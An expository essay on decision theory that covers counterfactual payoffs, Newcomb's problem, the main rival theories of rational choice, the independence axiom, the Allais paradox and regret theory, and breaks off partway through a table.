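# Counterfactual payoffs and the separability of utility across outcomes in decision theory

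## Branches, payoffs and predictors

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know for certain what its choice will bring. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. In expected utility theory, the dominant approach, the agent lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a number for how good it would be, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. The agent then picks the option with the largest total.

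An expected utility sum treats each possible outcome as having a worth of its own, regardless of what would have happened if things had gone differently. People do not always value outcomes this way. Losing a coin toss, for example, can feel worse when the prize was large. In other situations, mostly invented by philosophers, what an agent receives depends on what it would have done in circumstances that never came about. Both cases raise problems for the sum, but it helps to distinguish them from the start because the first concerns how people value outcomes and the second concerns what an agent receives.

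### The parts of a decision problem

An *act* is anything the agent can choose to do, and a *state* is a way the world might be that the agent does not control. Together they determine an *outcome*, which is what the agent ends up with, described in enough detail to cover everything it cares about. In the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act is a function from states to outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), going out without an umbrella is the function that maps rain to a miserable wet stroll and dry weather to a very comfortable one.

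Most differences between states do not matter to a given choice, so we group states into *branches*, the mutually exclusive ways an uncertain situation can turn out, such as heads and tails. Each branch has a *probability*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the agent is that this branch is the actual one. The probabilities of all the branches add up to 1. A *gamble* assigns an outcome to every branch.

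*Utility* is the number for how good an outcome is. It carries more information than a ranking does. Suppose someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok as a holiday destination, and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If this person would just as soon have Bangkok as a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits at 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative distances are not. (This way of measuring utility already assumes that a lottery is worth the weighted sum of its prizes, which is exactly what somebody who doubts the sum will want to see argued for.)

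Where a situation unfolds in stages, the usual picture of it is a *decision tree*, a diagram that forks wherever chance settles something or the agent makes a choice. A *policy* is a complete plan for such a tree. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define policies as mappings from observations to actions. An agent that will see either heads or tails, and can then answer yes or no, has four of them: yes either way, no either way, and the two that give different answers to the two faces. A single act with nothing to observe beforehand is the smallest case of a policy, so one formula can serve for both:

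V(π) = Σ p_i u(x_i)

Here π is the policy, x_i is the outcome it leads to in branch i, p_i is the probability of branch i, u is utility, and Σ is the sum over all branches.

p_i does not depend on the policy, which restricts how one may draw the branches. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She takes "pass" and "fail" as her branches, observes that not studying is more fun in both, and concludes that she need not study. But she forgets that studying changes how likely she is to pass. If she is 90 per cent confident of passing when she studies and 20 per cent when she doesn't, then on Schwarz's utilities studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. So either the branches must be independent of the act, or the probabilities must vary with it. The rival theories of choice below differ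 on what kind of independence is needed.

### Two ways of linking branches

In the formula above the branches meet only in the addition. A more general one leaves room for them to meet earlier:

V(π) = Σ p_i u(x_i(π), x_-i(π))

The symbol x_-i stands for the outcomes in all branches other than i. Writing x_i(π) instead of x_i shows that the outcome in branch i depends on the whole policy, possibly including parts that the agent never carries out in that branch.

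Branches can be linked in two ways. In *value dependence*, the utility function u depends on its second argument, so how good an outcome is depends on what happens, or would have happened, in another branch. In *payoff dependence*, changing only what π prescribes at a point the agent reaches in some other branch j can change the payoff x_i(π). Value dependence comes from what the agent cares about and payoff dependence from the situation it is in, and either can occur without the other.

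A small bet shows the difference. The agent wins $30 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $20 if it lands tails. For simplicity, utility equals dollars unless stated otherwise.

In the simplest case, the heads and tails branches are not linked. The agent accepts or declines before the toss and cares only about the money it ends up with. Heads contributes ½ × 30 = 15 and tails contributes ½ × (−20) = −10, so accepting is worth 5 and declining is worth 0. If the organiser raised the heads prize to $50, tails would still contribute −10.

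Now suppose the monetary payoffs stay the same but there is value dependence. The agent minds a loss more when it missed a bigger win, so if the coin lands tails, it subtracts a quarter of the difference between what it got and what it would have got on heads. Tails is then worth −20 − ¼ × 50 = −32.5, accepting is worth 15 − 16.25 = −1.25, and the agent declines. If the heads prize were $50, the value of tails would drop to −37.5, although the agent would lose the same $20. The quarter is invented, but the attitude is common enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who avoid a risk of ending up with nothing because they could have had $2,400 for sure.

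The earlier agent, which cares only about its own money, faces payoff dependence under different rules. Nobody collects a stake in advance. If the coin lands tails, the agent sees it and someone asks for $20, which the agent can refuse to pay. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets $30, but only if a *predictor* forecast that it would have paid on tails. A predictor is a party that sets payoffs according to a forecast of what the agent does or would do, and in this example the forecast is always right. The policy of paying on tails brings $30 on heads and −$20 on tails, so its expected value is $5. The policy of refusing brings nothing in either branch, so its expected value is $0. With larger sums, this problem is known as counterfactual mugging.

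The 5 is the same as in the plain bet, and the utilities still add up branch by branch. But the agent can no longer choose its action for each branch by looking at that branch alone, because the heads payoff depends on what the agent does on tails. And an agent that has just seen tails must hand over $20 for the sake of a *counterfactual payoff*, a payoff in a branch that the agent knows, or will come to know, is not the actual one.

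Both links already appear in a short post by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai's agent is unsure which of several programs its universe corresponds to. If its preferences about the run of one program are independent of what happens in the others, a probability for each program and a utility for each run can represent them. In general, Dai notes, utility has to apply to the whole list of runs at once, <E1, E2, E3, …>, which is value dependence in another notation. The payoff link appears in a few lines of code that raise the agent's balance after one result of a coin toss if a subroutine predicts that the agent would pay after the other result.

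### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, the best-known predictor problem, is simpler than the third coin bet because the agent observes nothing before choosing. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone, called one-boxing, or take both, called two-boxing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast is one-boxing. Nozick's predictor, so far as the agent knows, has never wrongly predicted such a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor has been right 99 per cent of the time, the figure used here. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has left, and nothing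 the agent does can change what is in the box.

None of this requires anything supernatural. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the conditions: the predictor cannot see the future, it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, the agent has ample time to think after the boxes are full or empty, and the agent wants only the money from this one episode. The predictor only has to be accurate enough for the two standard arguments to support different choices, which with these payoffs means any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

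One-boxers argue that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both boxes nearly always leave with a thousand, and the aim was to get as much money as possible. Two-boxers argue that the million is either there or it isn't, and in both cases taking the second box adds $1,000. Schwarz develops the two-boxers' argument by imagining a trusted friend who has looked inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice without looking at the signal, or even having the friend.

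Two-boxers also have an answer to the one-boxers' better record. People in business class are richer than people in economy, but that doesn't mean a business-class ticket makes anyone rich. Likewise, the one-boxers were offered better options and did not take the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a choice rather than a way of thinking, and that anyone can make that choice. That seems right, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that by the time of the choice it is too late to earn the reward. Neal, who counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus, sides with the two-boxers for any predictor that could be built today. But he makes an exception for a predictor that works by simulating the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether it was the original or the simulation, so its choice might determine whether the box is filled, and one-boxing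 would be correct even on causal grounds.

### Matching acts with gambles

Newcomb's problem is useful here mainly because it separates the main theories of rational choice.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities of outcomes depend on the option, but that only causal dependence counts. The agent therefore assigns the same probability p to a full box whichever act it considers, finds that two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for every p, and takes both boxes.

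*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by the probabilities the agent would have if it learned that it had chosen that act. One-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected payoff of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) also defend *functional decision theory* in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Under this theory, an agent's decision function is the procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice, and the agent asks which output of that function would give the best outcome. A good predictor's forecast depends on that same output, so the agent compares $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

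The evidential and functional agents have made the same calculations so far, but the smoking lesion problem separates them. In this problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes people to love smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, also causes cancer, which strikes only 1 per cent of people without the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent, at least on the standard version of the theory, abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A causal agent smokes. A functional agent also smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so the agent holds it fixed when imagining a different decision. To treat lesions and predictors differently, the functional agent has to reason about what would be true if a fixed mathematical function had a different output from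 the one it has. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that, and their formal definition takes a map of the relevant dependences as given.

*Updateless choice* means selecting a whole policy with the probabilities held before any observation, and acting on that policy after the observation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the discussion forum of that name, traces the idea to Dai's post, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives it as a procedure. The agent computes, for every mapping f from inputs to outputs,

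EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It stores the best mapping, f*, and when an input X arrives it returns f*(X) without calculating anything further.

Choosing a policy rather than an act makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because there is no input, but it matters in the coin bet with a predictor. An updateless agent compares the expected value of a policy of paying, 5, with that of refusing, 0, and so pays its $20 after seeing tails. A causal or evidential agent that first updates on tails expects only a loss of $20 and refuses, though it would willingly have committed to paying before the toss. Functional decision theory overlaps with updateless choice here, since the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also chooses among policies.

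These theories disagree about which gamble goes with which act. For a causal agent, one-boxing is a gamble that pays a million with probability p, where p is the same for two-boxing. For an evidential or functional agent, one-boxing pays a million with probability 0.99. All of these theories normally score the resulting gamble with the same weighted sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say this explicitly and cite the philosopher James Joyce, for whom decision theories are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and do not compete as theories of value. Dai was more guarded and called expected utility "a temporary placeholder" for handling uncertainty about mathematics.

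The scoring rule is still a separate choice, and it can reverse a verdict. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential or functional agent sees two gambles. One-boxing brings $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise; two-boxing brings $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 otherwise. An agent that ranked gambles by their worst outcome would compare $0 with $1,000 and take both boxes, without any causal reasoning. The weighted sum therefore needs its own defence, which traditionally rests on the independence axiom. This axiom requires that an agent's preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

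## How the independence axiom makes utility add up across branches

In a 1947 appendix to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated a few conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles, and proved that any agent who satisfies them ranks gambles as though it were computing expected utilities. Anyone who rejects the weighted sum therefore has to reject one of the conditions. Most critics have rejected independence, which the appendix did not list as a separate condition. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, notes that it emerged only gradually, as others reworked the proof after the war.

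### The axioms

For von Neumann and Morgenstern a gamble is just a list of outcomes with probabilities attached. Write A ≽ B for "the agent finds A at least as good as B", and pA + (1 − p)C for the mixture that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C can be outcomes or further gambles. The usual modern list has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
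- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, adds *reduction of compound lotteries*, which most presentations leave implicit in the notation. Under reduction, two gambles are equally good if they give every outcome the same overall probability, regardless of how many stages each has. For example, winning £5,000 if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row is as good as winning £5,000 for drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of eight.

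People have doubted nearly all of these axioms. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness the most questionable, since an agent may have no preference between gambles it will never face. Continuity looks too strong to anyone who thinks they would never risk death for £10, although the same person would probably cross a street to pick up a £10 note. Transitivity has fewer critics, because an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with and less money.

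### From independence to a weighted sum

In the holiday example above, Amsterdam was the worst destination, Cardiff the best, and Bangkok exactly as good as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Suppose someone offers a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of Bangkok, 20 per cent of Cardiff and 40 per cent of Amsterdam.

Independence lets the agent swap Bangkok for the equivalent ticket without making the gamble better or worse, because the other 60 per cent stays the same. Reduction means that only the overall chances matter, and the overall chance of Cardiff is 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.2 = 0.5. The gamble is therefore as good as an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, which puts it at 0.5 on the scale. The weighted sum of utilities, 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, is the same calculation. We don't need to assume that utilities add up, because the sum is just the agent's total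 chance of getting the best prize.

The general proof, for any finite list of outcomes, goes the same way:

1. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, with a best one, b, and a worst one, w.
2. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some mixture of b and w. Call the probability of b in that mixture u(x).
3. By independence, the agent can replace each outcome in a gamble with its equivalent mixture, one at a time, and remain indifferent throughout.
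4. By reduction, the result is a simple gamble that gives b with probability Σ p_i u(x_i) and w otherwise.
5. Of two such gambles, the one with the larger chance of b is better. This also follows from independence. If the chances of b are q and r, with q larger, the two gambles differ only in a slice of probability q − r, which goes to b in one and to w in the other, and b is better than w.

So the agent prefers whichever gamble has the larger Σ p_i u(x_i). Writing V for this total, we get

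V(pG + (1 − p)H) = pV(G) + (1 − p)V(H)

for any gambles G and H, which is what it means for preferences to be linear in probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from outcome x to outcome y changes the value of a gamble by (u(y) − u(x))/100, no matter what fills the other 99 points. Each outcome has its own score, and the agent never needs to look at the rest of the gamble to find it. (Utility still need not be proportional to money. A second million can be worth much less than the first.)

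Completeness and transitivity give a ranking, and continuity keeps it sensitive to probabilities, but many rules satisfy all three axioms and reduction without being weighted sums. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its average payoff in dollars minus a hundredth of its variance, the average squared distance from that average. A sure $10 is worth 10 to this agent, and a coin toss for $24 or nothing is worth 12 − 1.44 = 10.56, so the agent prefers the toss. If each option is then mixed, half and half, with a loss of $100, the mixture containing the sure $10 is worth −75.25 and the one containing the toss is worth −76.08. The preference flips, although the loss is equally likely either way. Independence rules out this reversal. An expected utility maximiser always satisfies independence, because the common outcome C adds the same term to both sums and cancels.

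### Savage's sure-thing principle

Savage wanted to derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences as well, so he could not state his condition in terms of probability mixtures and used branches instead. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, give roughly this condition. If two acts have the same outcomes as each other throughout some set of branches, then replacing those shared outcomes with different shared outcomes, and changing nothing else, must not change the preference between the acts.

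Savage introduced the idea with the example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win.

The reasoning is reliable only if buying the property does not affect who wins. The student who decided not to study for her exam overlooked this condition. Zaffalon and Miranda (2021) point out in *The Sure Thing* that the principle is not a law of logic and can fail, and they connect its failures to questions about causality. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also rely on the principle, but one-boxers think a purely causal condition is not enough.

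Even where the sure-thing principle is safe, it is weaker than independence. An agent who values an umbrella more in rain than in dry weather can satisfy the principle by adding up values measured on a different scale in each branch. Savage needed his full set of six postulates to get a single utility function multiplied by probabilities. Mongin complains that nearly everyone in the early debates, including Savage and his opponents, confused the sure-thing principle with independence.

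### Why goods in different branches should not complement each other

Ordinary goods are often not separable. *Separability* (Weirich, 2015) defines separability for things made of parts, such as baskets of groceries. One part is separable from the others if the ranking of its possible contents agrees with the ranking of whole baskets that differ only in that part, whatever the other parts contain. A diner who prefers ham to beef with or without cheese, and prefers cheese with either meat, has separable preferences over sandwiches. But someone who prefers a little pepper to a lot when eating it alone may prefer two dashes to one on a salad. The pepper and the salad are eaten together, so each can change the other's value.

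A gamble yields only one of its possible outcomes, so outcomes on different branches are never consumed together. In an example from HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a traveller prefers a Paris ticket to a London ticket, and so prefers the travel agency that offers a better chance of Paris. If both agencies then add the same chance of London theatre vouchers, the traveller has no reason to switch. Although the vouchers go well with a London ticket, the traveller would get them instead of a ticket, never along with one. Under independence, a London ticket and London vouchers can still complement each other as goods, but a chance of one does not complement a chance of the other.

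The economist Paul Samuelson's main argument for independence was that only one outcome of a gamble can occur. He presented it at a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952 and repeated it that year in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and must choose between two gambles on a coin flip. The first gives A on heads and C on tails, and the second gives B on heads and C on tails. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets C whichever gamble it chose. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets A or B, and it prefers A. Since the agent never gets C together with A or B, C cannot affect the comparison between them.

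Samuelson had been a sceptic until shortly before. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) traces his conversion to one sentence in a 1950 letter from Savage. If action I never has a better consequence than action II, whatever happens, and II has a better one in some possible event, then, Savage wrote, "any sane preferer would prefer II to I." How much this proves depends on what counts as a consequence. If consequences are final outcomes, the sentence is a dominance principle that opponents of expected utility also accepted. If a consequence can itself be a gamble, the sentence and reduction together imply independence, but then a sane person could reject the sentence.

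In *Rationality and the sure-thing principle* (1991), the philosopher John Broome defends separability by asking where an exception could come from. If getting nothing is worse because the agent might have had a million, he argues, then something in the branch where the agent gets nothing must make it worse, such as disappointment. That disappointment is part of the outcome and belongs in its description. Once the descriptions are complete, the value of one outcome no longer depends on another.

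So the argument needs outcomes that include everything the agent cares about in a branch. The danger is that an agent that can relabel outcomes freely will never violate independence.

I think the more serious gap is elsewhere.

 

Exclusivity shows that the prizes cannot interact, but not that the agent should value a gamble only for its prizes. Before the toss the agent holds the whole gamble, which has features that no single branch has, such as a wide spread or freedom from risk. The variance-averse agent above knows it can't collect both prizes, but it dislikes spread. The French economist Maurice Allais objected to Samuelson on similar grounds, arguing that Samuelson's reasoning takes the position of someone who already knows how the coin landed and so leaves out how the chances combine beforehand.

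Whether outcomes are mutually exclusive also has no bearing on whether the payoff in one depends on what the agent would do in another. In the coin bet with a predictor, heads and tails are mutually exclusive, as in any other coin bet, but the heads payoff still depends on what the agent would do on tails.

### The Allais gambles

Allais led the opposition to expected utility at the Paris conference. He gave Savage one or more choice problems, apparently outside the formal sessions, and Savage's answers violated Savage's own theory. Allais published the best-known problem in 1953 with prizes of 100 and 500 million francs, though writers today usually state the prizes in dollars.

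In the first choice, gamble 1A gives $1 million for certain. Gamble 1B gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second choice, gamble 2A gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing, and gamble 2B gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. Many people choose 1A and 2B.

Savage replied by laying out gambles like these as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets:

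| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 2B | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in 1A as in 1B, and the same in 2A as in 2B. On tickets 1 to 11, the choice between 1A and 1B is identical to the choice between 2A and 2B. By the sure-thing principle, an agent that prefers 1A to 1B must therefore prefer 2A to 2B.

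No utility function can rescue the popular pair of choices. Preferring 1A to 1B requires

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring 2B to 2A requires

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) leaves

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m),

which is the reverse. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($5m) = 1, the choice of 1A means that $1 million has a utility above 10/11, and the choice of 2B means that it has a utility below 10/11. Extreme caution about money does not help. An agent for whom the first million is worth more than ten times the other four together should take 1A, but it should then take 2A as well.

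The same conflict arises with independence. Let L be a gamble that gives $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Then 1A is an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and 1B is an 11 per cent chance of L, each mixed with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Gambles 2A and 2B replace that 89 per cent chance of $1 million with an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Under independence, this change should not affect whether someone prefers A or B.

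Savage admitted that he was at first drawn to the equivalents of 1A and 2B. After working through the table, he changed his mind and regarded his initial answer to the second choice as a mistake.

Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other tables fit the gambles equally well. If the ten winning tickets of 2B are moved from numbers 2–11 to 91–100, every probability stays the same, but covering up the common tickets no longer makes the two choices identical. Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious for this reason, which seems too harsh. Anyone who accepts reduction is indifferent to how the organiser numbers the tickets, and can use whichever numbering makes the comparison easiest. But Savage then needs reduction as well as the sure-thing principle, and an agent that compares its winnings with what the same ticket would have won under the other gamble may well care about the numbering. *Reconsiderations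 in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests moving the dispute away from independence and towards transitivity and reduction.

### What people choose

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment in 1979, using smaller sums. In the first problem, people chose between 2,400 shekels for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they chose between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. In both problems, the option with the larger prize is worth nine shekels more on average. Even so, 82 per cent took the certain 2,400 in the first problem, while 83 per cent chose the 33 per cent chance of 2,500 in the second.

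Mongin reports that 61 per cent made both choices. (If the same people answered both questions, the share must be at least 65 per cent, so the reported figures are slightly inconsistent.) He also warns that Kahneman and Tversky had carefully tuned their amounts. Across five studies from 1968 to 1979, between 27 and 61 per cent of subjects violated expected utility. Apart from Kahneman and Tversky's, most of the figures were between 27 and 42 per cent. The groups were small, with 19 to 72 people each.

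Carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain why a third of subjects break the axiom. Careless people should err in both directions, but most violators choose the equivalent of 1A with 2B, not 1B with 2A. The pattern also appears when subjects can see the common tickets. Kenneth MacCrimmon gave businessmen a version with 100 numbered balls, in which they could see which balls paid the same under both options, and about 40 per cent still made the paradoxical choices at first.

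Other tests have found that the pattern can weaken or have a different explanation. The economists John List and Michael Haigh found in 2005 that professional traders violated expected utility less often than students did. In 2021 Elif Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues tried to separate the appeal of certainty from the fear of getting nothing. They added a choice between two gambles that each give an 89 per cent chance of $8 million. The first also gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, while the second gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Neither gamble has a certain payoff, but only the second can leave the agent with nothing. They found a significant aversion to the chance of nothing and no significant effect of certainty. This matters for any theory that explains the Allais choices by a special preference for sure things.

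These experiments refute the axioms taken together, but not independence in particular, since the subjects might be violating reduction instead. Most decision theorists blame independence anyway. Mongin suspects they do so largely because alternatives to expected utility are easier to work out mathematically if they keep reduction.

### Allais's claim that the choices are rational

Allais was mainly disputing whether a rational person has to obey expected utility theory. He thought everyone already agreed that people violate it, and he was nearly right. Samuelson, who disagreed with him about rationality, told the Paris conference that the theory was "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how real people behave.

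Allais defined a rational agent as one that orders its options consistently, uses objective probabilities where it can get them, and never prefers a gamble that another one dominates. These conditions do not imply that the agent maximizes expected utility. His opponents could answer that the definition required too little, so Allais proposed to look at how people whom everyone would call rational actually choose. He offered his gambles as a case where very prudent people choose 1A and 2B.

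He gave two reasons in their defence. One is that a prudent person values certainty, and 1A offers a large sum for certain, whereas 2A and 2B are both long shots. The other is that chances complement one another. A 1 per cent chance of winning nothing stands out in 1B, where it is the only way to lose, but is hardly noticeable when it raises the chance of winning nothing from 89 to 90 per cent.

The engineer Georges Morlat gave an example at the conference in which no option has a certain outcome. In the first choice, the safer option carries a 1 per cent risk of the guillotine, a 49 per cent chance of 1,000 francs and a 50 per cent chance of 2,000 francs. The riskier option carries a 2 per cent risk of the guillotine, a 48 per cent chance of 1,000 francs and a 50 per cent chance of a million. The second choice replaces a 48 per cent chance of 1,000 francs with a 48 per cent chance of the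 guillotine in both options, which raises the risks of death to 49 and 50 per cent. Morlat reported that many sensible people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. This pattern also violates independence, and is hard to attribute to confusion about small sums.

Mongin argues that Allais's reasons are real reasons, which is enough to defend choosing 1A and 2B against the charge of irrationality, but that they do not show that choosing 1A and 2A is irrational for anyone. Allais sometimes wanted to show the stronger claim that obeying expected utility would be irrational for some people. At least one of his arguments fails because of a mathematical error, which Broome (1985) found in *A mistaken argument against the expected utility theory of rationality*.

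Some experiments of the 1970s bear on the weaker claim because they asked people to reflect. Reflection evidently did not always change people's minds as it had changed Savage's. Paul Slovic and Tversky had subjects read prepared arguments and then choose again, and violations of the axiom persisted. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson had 19 people rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. On average, they rated rules in the style of expected utility lower than a rule of preferring certainty, though they rated most rules fairly high.

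This persistence makes it unlikely that the Allais choices are slips, but people can also stand by a mistake. Anyone defending 1A and 2B still has to explain why tickets 12 to 100 should matter when they pay the same under either option in each pair. Either those tickets change what it is like to draw ticket 1 and get nothing, or the agent cares about a feature of the whole gamble that is not part of any single outcome.

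## Utility that depends on what would otherwise have happened

If the other tickets change what it is like to draw ticket 1 and get nothing, the agent can still maximise expected utility, as long as its utility function depends on more than the money it receives. Every proposal below keeps the weighted sum and lets u depend on outcomes that did not occur. It is difficult to do this without making every possible pattern of choice count as rational.

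### Redescribing the outcomes

Broome thought that an outcome's description should include whatever makes it worse, and he treated the Allais choices this way. An agent that draws ticket 1 gets nothing whether it picked 1B or 2B, but by picking 1B it gave up a sure million, while by picking 2B it gave up only another long shot. If these are different outcomes, gambles 1B and 2B no longer match on tickets 1 to 11, and Savage's argument from the table fails.

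The inequalities no longer conflict either. Put nothing at 0 and $5 million at 1, and let r be how much worse it is to get nothing after passing up a sure million. Preferring 1A to 1B now requires

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 − 0.01r,

and preferring 2B to 2A requires

0.10 > 0.11 u($1m).

If $1 million has a utility of 0.9, then 0.11 u($1m) is 0.099, and both conditions hold for any r above 0.1. The agent only has to mind missing out on $1 million just over a tenth as much as it would value going from nothing to $5 million.

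However, redescribing outcomes can make almost any preferences satisfy the axioms. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A violates transitivity. But if "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different outcomes, and likewise for B and C, the agent's preferences fit a transitive ranking of six outcomes. If such redescriptions were always allowed, the axioms would forbid nothing.

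Broome replied that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Having turned down a sure million might be such a difference, but having had B available presumably isn't. With this restriction the axioms again rule out some preferences, but which ones they rule out depends on a judgement about reasons that the axioms don't supply. Two people can agree completely about independence and still disagree about whether the Allais choices are irrational, because one finds regret over an unlucky draw silly and the other finds it sensible.

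Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, accept the spirit of this approach but find it unsatisfying, because calling an outcome regrettable or fair does not explain how the available acts make it so, and each new puzzle needs a new property. Broome recognised that the approach also creates a technical problem in Savage's framework, which assumes that the agent can rank every assignment of outcomes to branches. If one outcome is "a million that was certain from the start", the agent must be able to rank an act that gives it on heads and nothing on tails, but no such act is possible.

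### Regret over the other act

Regret theory replaces the verbal description with a formula. David Bell published a version in 1982, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. In the version of Bell's formula that Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) give in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, the agent chooses between two acts, 0 and 1, which would pay y_0 and y_1 in the branch that occurs. Choosing act d is worth

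y_d + f(y_d − y_(1−d)), where f(r) = 1 − e^(−λr)

and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of regret. When the chosen act has done better than the other one, f adds a little rejoicing, never more than 1. When it has done worse, f is negative and grows fast with the size of the shortfall.

With regret, the missed outcome is the one that the other act would have paid in the same branch. The agent in the small coin bet at the start, who minded missing the bigger heads prize, instead compared two branches of the same bet. People usually call that disappointment. Both are value dependence, but regret requires the agent to know which payoffs of the two gambles occur in the same branch, whereas disappointment requires it to know only the gamble it chose.

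Koch and colleagues apply the formula to another pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so these preferences violate independence in the same way as the Allais choices. If λ is 0.003 and the two gambles in each pair are separate draws, the sure $3,000 is worth about 2,985 and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 about 1,580. In the second pair, the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth about −820. The 25 per cent chance of $3,000 is worth about −23,700, because someone who chooses it may have to live with having missed $4,000. These values match both of the common preferences.

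The regret has to be very strong to produce this pattern. At λ = 0.003, getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. At the smallest λ that produces the pattern, roughly 0.0023, it is still as bad as losing $10,500. A utility function with diminishing returns to money would need less regret, so this is best read as a proof that the formula can fit the choices, not as an estimate of how much regret people feel.

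Bell's explanation also depends on treating the gambles as separate draws. In Savage's table, where both gambles in a pair use the same ticket, tickets 12 to 100 cause no regret and tickets 1 to 11 cause the same regret in both choices. An agent with Bell's utility function must therefore choose 1A and 2A, or 1B and 2B. But many of MacCrimmon's businessmen made the paradoxical choices with the common balls clearly visible. Regret over what the same ball would have paid can't explain their choices. Regret over having given up a certainty could, but that regret is part of Broome's description, not Bell's formula.

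### Preferences that go in a circle

Regret theory has a worse problem, which three acts and three equally likely branches are enough to show.

| Act | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 |
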